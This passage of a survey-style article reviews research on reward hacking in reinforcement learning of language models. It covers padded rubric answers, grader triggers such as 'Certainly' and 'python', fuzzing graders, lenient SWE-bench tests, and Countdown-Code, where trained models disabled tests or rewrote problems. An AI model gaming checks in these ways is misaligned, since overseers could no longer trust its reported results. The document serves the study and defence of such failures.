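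Both explanations seem to be partly right. When the score is a sum and no criterion penalizes padding, extra material often raises the score and doesn't lower it. Grouping reduces the gain from extra material, and the added criterion penalizes it. Together, the two changes recover about 60 percent of the loss, so neither paper has yet explained all of it.

### Why some subjects suffer more

The researchers repeated the training in science, dialogue and creative writing. For this comparison, they measured appropriateness with four criteria that suit any subject, including one against unnecessary or repeated material. They also measured how much the additive reward gives for naming an item and for adding correct, relevant material that nobody asked for.

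| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for added material | Appropriateness after additive training | After ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The loss is largest in medicine, which also has the largest reward for merely naming items. Science criteria tend to require a derivation, so naming an item left the score unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The policy can still gain by adding real but unnecessary material, and the paper attributes the loss in science to this.

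These measurements don't predict the rest of the pattern very well. Both kinds of addition earn more in dialogue than in science, yet dialogue lost less. Extra material earns slightly more in writing than in dialogue, yet appropriateness rose in writing, and the paper doesn't explain why. The rubrics also differ, since science questions average 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the other subjects have 27 to 32, all with positive weights. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

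Regrouping also worked less well in science. When the criteria kept their original wording, grouping them or giving a holistic mark recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Where the criteria already demand substance, rewriting them seems to matter more than grouping them.

Users sometimes want a long answer. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully a model covers the research on a question, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the additive reward scored 62.9.

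### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can look for missing criteria before a policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that attacks a rubric and then repairs it. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that adds that Paris is in Asia gets full marks.

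RubricArmor works in rounds:

1. A language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it.
2. The ordinary grader checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A separate grader, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.
4. If both checks succeed, another model revises the rubric.
5. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria have survived.

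The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. Rubrics don't grow much (on one benchmark, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66), so most repairs make criteria more precise instead of adding new ones.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt favoured the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, while repaired rubrics did so 77.1 percent of the time. When the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7 percent, perhaps because some of the resulting repairs penalised good answers.

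They then trained three small models on 2,000 prompts with rubrics from several methods. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style, but in eight of the 13 it led the next-best method by less than a point. The evidence about reward hacking is indirect, as the paper says, because these scores are for finished models and don't show whether the proxy and truth scores diverged during training. The method also depends on a language model to recognise serious faults, so the rubric leaves out any that the model can't detect.

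*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improves rubrics by comparing good answers instead of inventing bad ones, because training concentrates on answers with high proxy scores. In theory, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its proxy score. If proxy scores are initially spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of answers ends up with 63 percent of the probability. Ranking mistakes among the best answers therefore do far more harm than mistakes among poor ones.

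In each round, a language model reads the two answers that score highest under the current rubric and revises the criteria to tell them apart. In one case, about a patient with serious symptoms, it added a requirement to mention the urgent scan that would confirm the diagnosis. In the medical domain, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model began to fall after about 60 training steps with the original rubrics, and after about 160 with rubrics refined on several varied pairs.

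Both methods still add up the criteria and instruct the model that writes them to put one requirement in each. This makes verdicts easier to check, but it also produces the separate, interchangeable points that grouping is meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted average isn't the best way to combine criteria and leave the matter for later work. Offsetting is a smaller danger for RubricArmor because its rubrics are short. With fewer than five equally weighted criteria, a response that misses one loses at least a fifth of the score, compared with about 4 percent in a rubric of 26.

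## Which proxy errors do harm, tested against an exact truth score

In the rubric experiments, the truth score came from other language models, which also make mistakes. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi computed their truth score exactly, so they could add one known error at a time to the training grader and measure its effect on the model.

### A task with computable reasons

The model must explain why an automated access check allowed or blocked a request, such as an AI agent's request to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the target domain, the user's role and the number of past violations. The check applies the first matching rule in an ordered list. Engineers call such a list a policy, but this section uses the word *gate* because "policy" can also mean the model in training.

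Only 124,416 combinations of features are possible, so a program can work out the decision for each one and test reasons exactly. A set of features is *sufficient* for a decision if the decision stays the same however the other features change. A sufficient set is *minimal* if leaving out any of its features would make it insufficient. In an invented example, a gate blocks interns from sending data to public websites and allows everything else. When it blocks an intern from doing this, the only minimal sufficient set consists of the role and the target domain.

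A fixed program lists the features that an explanation cites. *Precision* is the share of these that belong to some minimal reason. *Recall* is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever minimal reason it covers best. If $E$ is the set of cited features, $m$ stands for a minimal reason and $U$ contains every feature that appears in at least one, then

$$P=\frac{|E\cap U|}{|E|},\qquad R=\max_m\frac{|E\cap m|}{|m|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

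$F_1$ is low whenever precision or recall is low. The truth score is $F_1$ minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. It is exact only about which features an explanation cites, so an explanation that cites the right features and then contradicts itself can still get full marks.

### Auditing a grader before training

One of the degraded graders, the *sufficiency proxy*, scores only how fully the cited features determine the decision. In the example, suppose this score is the share of requests with the same cited values that get the same decision, and that there are four kinds of target domain. An intern's request is then blocked in one case out of four.

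| Features cited | Precision | Recall | Truth score | Sufficiency proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and domain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Role only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| All ten | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The selection error is the share of pairs in which the grader ranks the worse explanation higher, with a tie counted as half. The sufficiency proxy correctly ranks the first explanation above the second, ties the first with the third, and wrongly ranks the third above the second. Its selection error is therefore $(0+\tfrac12+1)/3=0.5$.

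The *signed gap* is the average proxy score minus the average truth score, here about +0.08. A grader is *optimistic* if its gap is positive and *pessimistic* if its gap is negative. A uniformly harsh grader has a negative gap but a selection error of zero.

The audit needs no trained model. For each of 60 requests, the researchers generated six kinds of explanation from templates: a correct one, a half-complete one, one padded with every feature, a bare decision, a wrong decision, and one with only irrelevant features. They scored these texts with each grader and compared the results with the exact truth scores.

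### Four outcomes of training

They then trained Qwen3-4B against each grader for 150 steps, with eight responses per step and GRPO's group comparison. The model had already learned the task from examples and started with a truth score of 0.731 on 96 requests from gates it never trained on. Where the table gives two values, they come from separate runs.

| Training grader | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps without a signal | Final truth score |
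|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact truth score | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Gate with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
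| Some features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model grader | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

The policy trained against the sufficiency proxy learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. In the first run, the proxy score on unseen gates ended at 0.940 while the truth score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. It received the maximum proxy score despite a precision of 0.375 and a truth score of 0.55. The explanations became slightly shorter in words, so an evaluator watching for growing length, the obvious warning sign in the medical runs, would have missed the padding.

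The decision-only grader checks only whether the explanation states the right decision, not whether its reasons are true. Nearly every response passed, so the scores in a group were almost always identical and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The truth score hardly changed. A perfect training score in such a run is not evidence that the reasons are true.

Noise flips each feature between cited and uncited with a fixed probability before the grader computes the score. At 15 percent, about 80 percent of explanations have at least one of their ten features flipped. The flips narrow the score gap between good and bad explanations. If three features matter, an explanation that cites just those three drops from 1 to about 0.77 on average, while one that cites all ten drops only from 0.46 to 0.44. The paper calls the result dilution, which seems too mild for the runs at 15 and 30 percent,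 since they ended below the starting score and about as low as the padded runs.

The harmless errors mostly preserved rankings. Deleting one rule from the grader's copy of a gate changed up to 10 percent of its decisions and made the proxy scores far too low, but the policies trained on them did as well as those trained on the truth score. Merging related features, such as three flags about a request's content, also did little harm, although one of the two runs fell just outside the range the researchers had set for "harmless".

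The language-model grader, Claude Haiku, had overrated the starting model's explanations (0.884 against a true 0.731), so the researchers expected reward hacking, but the policy ended at 0.865. The later audit found few ranking errors and a slightly negative signed gap. The gap had been positive on the starting model's explanations, so it depends on which texts are scored. This was a single run of one grader with the narrow job of listing the features in a short text, so it is weak support for language-model graders in general.

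### From the audit to the damage

Arunkumar V and Gandhudi define a run's *damage* as its shortfall from the average final truth score of the runs trained on the exact score, 0.871. They fitted it with

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which the group's scores differed. The coefficient $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives $1.81\times0.209\times0.547\approx0.207$, and the actual damage was 0.204. It does worse for the decision-only grader, where it predicts 0.07 and the damage was 0.16.

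They fitted this to 13 points after the runs, so their replication is the real test. They rewrote the training code and tried eight further configurations with two small models. Training on the sufficiency proxy did damage in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. In their tests, neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference.

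The ratio between the two coefficients was 2.3 in the original study and 3.2 in the replication configuration closest to it, but the replication's 95 percent interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. Comparing graders with similar selection errors gives clearer evidence.

| Grader | Selection error | Original damage | Replication damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | 0.204, 0.232 | 0.083, 0.093 |
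| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | 0.193, 0.223 | 0.018, 0.012 |

In the original runs, noise did as much damage as optimism. The formula gives optimistic graders a larger coefficient because about half of their steps had no signal, so the same damage came from fewer updates. In the replication, the optimistic graders were much worse. The replication is therefore better evidence that an evaluator who has to choose should prefer a grader that is too strict.

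A run without a signal can still do harm. In the replication, the decision-only grader lowered the truth score by 0.019 with one random seed and by 0.094 with another, and the larger drop was as much as the sufficiency proxy caused. The grader's own score was nearly perfect both times.

These results all come from a recent preprint on one narrow task, with models of about 4 billion parameters and mostly one run per setting. The audit looks useful for distinguishing dangerous graders from tolerable ones, but it can't yet predict how much a given grader will lower the truth score.

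### A combined score that hid the padding

The researchers also tested the finished models on real access rules. They converted 14 public rule sets into gates and used 80 requests from five of them.

| Model | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the task | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| After learning from examples | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.746 |
| Trained on the truth score | 0.754, 0.750 | 0.829, 0.804 | 0.740, 0.745 |
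| Trained on the sufficiency proxy | 0.702 | 0.965 | 0.779 |

The model that had learned to pad got the highest $F_1$. It cited nearly every feature, which gave it almost perfect recall and reduced its precision only slightly, because most features in these gates evidently belong to some minimal reason. The same formula had revealed the padding on the artificial gates.

Reporting recall and precision separately reveals the model's padding. Its recall is close to 1, but its precision is about 5 points below that of the models trained on the truth score. With only 80 requests, the precision gap alone would not be convincing, and the $F_1$ intervals do not separate any of the models. An evaluator who looked only at $F_1$ would have found no reason for concern and might have picked the padded model.

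### How much random error training tolerates

Several other groups have asked how inaccurate a grader can be before training fails, and their answers seem to conflict. Most of them study graders that simply accept or reject an answer. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts (its false positive rate) and $b$ the share of correct answers that it rejects (its false negative rate). If the errors are otherwise random, an answer with truth score $r^\star$ (1 or 0) gets an average proxy score of

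$$a+J\,r^\star,\qquad J=1-a-b$$

The constant $a$ cancels in a group comparison, so the errors multiply the signal by $J$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, under GRPO, the policy learns if $J$ is positive, drifts if $J$ is zero, and gets worse if $J$ is negative. While $J$ stays positive, noise mainly affects how long learning takes.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on short Python problems with three unit tests each. With probability $p$, they reversed every test result for all responses to a prompt. A reversal flips the sign of each advantage, so the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, or 60 percent of it when $p=0.2$. Qwen3-8B stayed within one point of its noise-free score of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20 percent, but its score dropped substantially at 40 percent. The uncertainty range for the change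 in score at 20 percent noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and they say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

Errors also do more harm when they affect individual responses or test results than when they affect whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues applied 10 percent noise to whole groups, the best score during training was 0.891, compared with 0.900 without noise. The same rate gave 0.864 when applied to individual responses and 0.854 when applied to individual test results. Reversing a whole group preserves the size of every difference between its responses, while separate errors scramble the order within the group. The noise in the access task flips single features, which is the more harmful kind, so its damage at 15 percent is consistent with the small losses from group noise at the same rate.

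The paper's title describes its results with random noise better than its results with real graders. In the experiment with real graders, the researchers replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter grader reached 0.871. Training with a 4-billion-parameter grader peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Each result comes from one run.

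### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *systematic* if it depends on a property of the question or the response, such as a particular word. Systematic errors follow a pattern, so training can teach the policy to exploit them or steer clear of them, whereas random errors offer it no pattern to learn. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer, and added one error at a time to the grader.

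| Error | What the policy did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at moderate rates | Learned the task | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Stopped using the format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Qwen switched to Chinese | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Settled for approximations | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Added the word to mostly correct reasoning | Plateau |
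| Accepts anything containing "python" | Wrote code and made up its output | Collapse |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 85.6 percent with an accurate grader, 64.3 percent with a grader fooled by the word "Certainly", and 0.6 percent with one fooled by "python". Both words fooled the grader in the same way, but the model's accompanying habits differed.

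Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. Training collapsed when a trigger was common at the start and accompanied wrong answers, but tended to plateau when it accompanied correct ones. Rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared, much as self-praise at first failed to spread in the CHERRL experiments.

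A grader's overall error rate can't show which errors do harm. In one test, researchers changed the grader that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. The grader then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Arunkumar V and Gandhudi present selection error, weighted by the share of steps with a signal, as the predictor that an error rate fails to be. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, this claims too much. Take one correct and one wrong answer. The grader prefers the wrong one with probability $ab$ and ties them with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$. Counting ties as half gives

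$$\text{selection error}=\frac{a+b}{2}=\frac{1-J}{2}$$

Selection error is then another way of writing $J$. If it were measured on the starting model's answers, it would also have favoured the one-sided grader that did more harm. The access-task audit did better because its test texts included padded explanations, so it covered the exploit before the policy adopted it. An audit can do this only if someone thinks of the exploit in advance.

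The distinction between optimistic and pessimistic graders is better supported, because in both studies the exploits came from graders that gave too much credit. But wrongly accepted answers don't always lead to an exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, the faulty test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) inflated the training reward but left accuracy on separate tests unchanged.

### Why random errors sometimes cost more

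Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested the prediction that noise only slows learning. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with random errors in the grader. Drawing many more responses per prompt did not close the accuracy gap. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi cite the paper as finding that false negatives did more damage than false positives. In the code experiments in *Rate or Fate?*, false positives did more damage at equal $J$.

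The share of answers that are correct may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose a grader makes only one kind of error, at a rate of 30 percent, so that $J=0.7$. If 20 percent of the policy's answers are correct, the correlation between the proxy and truth scores is 0.56 when the errors are false positives and 0.81 when they are false negatives. If 80 percent are correct, the two figures swap. False positives should therefore hurt more on hard tasks and false negatives on easy ones. In the code experiments, even the policy trained without noise scored about 21 percent.

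A KL penalty can turn a delay into a permanent loss. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises $a+JV-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $V$ is the expected truth score. This has the same solution as maximising

$$V-\frac{\beta}{J}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With $J=0.4$, the penalty is effectively 2.5 times as strong, so the policy stops closer to the starting model however long it trains. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the exact factor. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and a fixed budget, and found losses of up to 30.7 points from random errors. Gupta and Joshi use a similar argument to explain these losses. El Mansouri and colleagues' runs also lacked GRPO's clipping rule, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

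Other training settings can matter as much as proxy errors. In an early version of the access task, training with 15 percent noise collapsed to a truth score of 0.083, compared with 0.678 in the final version. The final version halved the learning rate, doubled the group size and capped the size of each update, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change. One early run collapsed to 0.401 even though the policy trained on the truth score.

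Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the model. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that the survey describes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test when rewards were reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30 percent of questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so published tolerance figures may not hold for other models.

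Developers who know a grader's error rates can correct the training update for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this, and estimates the false negative rate during training by having a second grader review some rejected answers. According to the survey, the correction gains 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward with real graders. The method assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, so there is little reason to expect it to stop a policy that has found a word like "python".

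Egashira and colleagues tried using the accurate grader for some of the steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the loss in the runs that had reached a plateau. Preventing collapse required using it for every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### Searching for exploits before training

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looks for exploitable errors in a grader by *fuzzing*, a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. The system takes tasks with known answers and generates faulty responses, such as one with contradictory final answers or a program that prints the expected output without computing it. It then compares the verdicts of a loose and a strict version of the same grader. Every response that only the loose version accepts points to a possible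 exploit.

The loose mathematics grader accepted 83 percent of the wrong responses, and the strict one accepted none. Ray built the bugs into the loose grader himself, so the 83 percent doesn't indicate how common such errors are in practice. The results of repairing the grader step by step are more useful. Requiring a marked final answer cut the rate from 83 to 23 percent, and reading numbers strictly cut it to zero.

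He also tested existing software, including the widely used checker math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 responses that his strict rules count as wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer, which some developers would consider acceptable. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 percent of all responses, compared with 90 percent for math-verify. A third program, which checks the format of tool requests, rejected all 80 faulty requests only because it couldn't parse any of them. A false positive rate of zero is therefore informative only if we also know what share of responses the grader can read.

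Ray used simple search methods rather than training a language model. These methods choose among ready-made response templates and learn only from the grader's score. With the loose mathematics grader, one of them reached an average reward of 0.967, while the strict grader accepted only 15 percent of its responses. In 94 of 100 trials, a search found an exploit within two queries. The templates already contained the exploits, so a real policy might take much longer to find one.

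## Passing the tests and doing the task in programming work

Programming ought to suit a proxy score because a computer can run code to check whether it works, though many programming tasks are much larger than the short answers that Ray's graders check. A *coding agent* is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. It receives a software project and a description of a fault or missing feature, and it submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The usual proxy score is whether the patch passes a suite of tests that the agent can't see. The natural truth score is whether the patch meets the standard of the project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to merge. They want a patch to work on untested inputs and to be complete, documented and readable.

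### Patches that pass and still need work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) applies both standards to the same patches. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, chose 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken a human developer between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the human author's tests in 38 percent of its attempts, give or take 19 points.

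METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand for five kinds of fault. A patch counted as fit to merge only if it had none of them, and no patch qualified.

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
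| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests were more likely to have working core functionality, but they did little better than the others on the remaining criteria. The result of zero also depends on requiring a patch to meet every criterion. If each criterion earned a fifth of a point, the patches that passed would average 0.35 and the others about 0.17. The passing patches were far from worthless, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make one mergeable, about a third of the average time for the whole task.

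Four passing patches is also a very small sample. Even if maintainers would accept half of all such patches, they would reject all four in a sample of that size about 6 percent of the time. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of either project.

### What maintainers would merge

A larger study fixed both weaknesses. In March, METR (2026) published reviews by four maintainers of three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers judged 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. A patch passes the benchmark if it passes the test files that came with the original human fix. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, an instruction that favoured the models.

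Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, and METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50 percent.

Averaged over the models, the pass rate on the tests was 34.9 points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These gaps imply that about 58 percent of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. So the maintainers accepted about two in five of the patches that had passed. They rejected some over style or the project's conventions. Others had faults that tests are meant to catch, because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

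METR also converted both scores into a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but ties for last when judged by the maintainers, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. The exact figures are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, so METR trusts only the broad result that tests greatly overstate the time horizon.

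The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the study's percentages can't be applied to the models of late 2026. The gap between pass rates and acceptance rates may have narrowed, since the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. But METR's trend is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but among models that were the best available at release the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

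The study also gave each agent a single attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could come from the project or from the reviewer.

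### Tests that reject correct patches

METR assumed that a patch that failed the tests would also have failed the review. Its maintainers checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Tests reject valid patches much more often on harder tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that at least 82 of the problems (59.4 percent) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 had trouble solving. The 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, but the true share of faulty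 problems could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function by a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a human patch that fixed three.

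A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized the original patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one, it recalled the software release that introduced the required parameter. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The score on these tasks partly measures what the model saw in training.

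OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. After agents investigated, a researcher made the final decision that 200 tasks were broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

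Yet the best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points of that score, and at least 10 points must come from broken tasks. The model therefore passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that check too little and accept incomplete patches. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1 percent. The other passes may come from lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or from memory.

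In reinforcement learning, an overly strict test mostly wastes effort, since a GRPO group in which every response fails produces no update. The test becomes harmful when passing depends on something unrelated to quality, such as a remembered function name.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

A test that is too lenient gives a wrong patch the same reward as a correct one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The task requires the code to convert a database password to text before handing it to another program. The original test uses only passwords that are already text, so 25 wrong patches pass it even though they leave out the conversion.

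The benchmark's procedure makes such gaps more likely because it runs only the test files that the human author changed. A patch can break behaviour that those files don't cover and still pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes this problem and estimates that wrong patches inflated the reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

*RoboBugBench* (2026) cites a finding that 77 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept at least one incorrect patch. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 6.2-point estimate, though it sounds far worse. The 77 percent measures how many tasks can be exploited, and it grows as people search harder, because one wrong patch that passes is enough to count a task as faulty. The 6.2 points measure how much the gaps had actually helped the agents on the leaderboard. The smaller number matters more for a finished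 agent that never trained on these tests, but the larger one becomes relevant during training, when a policy makes many attempts and keeps what works.

Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. *Veritas* (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from the human reference patches in DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks. In 36 of 106 tasks, a patch with a block missing still received full marks. Some of the removed blocks may have been unnecessary, but that seems unlikely to explain a third of the tasks. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a command line, the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output that reviewers confirmed was defective.

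Developers can repair some of this before training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) turned wrong patches that had passed into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. However, when two human reviewers checked a sample of 15 patches, one agreed that only 10 were wrong and the other only 12.

### A game with a test that the model can edit

The benchmark studies compare finished models, so they can't show that training on tests caused the faults. A model not trained on tests might also neglect documentation. To isolate the effect of training, researchers need tasks that let them score the visible check and the real task separately.

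*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns an arithmetic game into a programming task with two scores. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can change both. The proxy score is 1 if the test reports success. The truth score is 1 only if a separate program confirms that the expression solves the original problem. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by solving the problem, changing it to an easier one, or disabling the test.

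Only two of the eight models trained with GRPO on the proxy score learned to cheat, both from the Qwen2.5 family. The other six got better at the real task even though the exploit was available throughout.

The result changed when the researchers first trained the models to imitate another model's solutions, a common preparation for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers usually do. This filter can't remove successful cheats, because they pass by definition. About 1.2 percent of the 15,599 remaining examples were cheats.

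Most of the models that had resisted now learned to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the share of responses that cheated peaked between 80 and 90 percent during training and exceeded 96 percent in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. The imitation examples also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the problem instead.

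These results fit the CHERRL experiments, in which rare features took a long time to spread. Here a few examples were enough for the policy to sometimes try cheating. The proportion of cheats seems to matter more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time when 100 of 2,000 examples were cheats, but stayed below 20 percent when almost twice as many cheats were spread over the full set.

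### The same model with a weak and a strict checker

Khalifa and colleagues varied what the model had seen before reinforcement learning. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) instead varied the grader in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their tasks describe some trains and label each as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logic program that states the rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

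The weak checker only tests whether the program gives each train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The strict checker renames every train and car and then runs the same program, so a list of the old names fails but a real rule still works.

The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, with identical settings except for the checker. For the copy trained with the weak checker, scores from both checkers rose together until around step 250. The weak checker's score then kept rising while the strict checker's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak checker caused the listing, though each condition had only one run.

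The strict checker also misses some shortcuts, because it changes names but not colours or other attributes. A program that identifies each eastbound train by its particular combination of attributes would still pass without containing any general rule.

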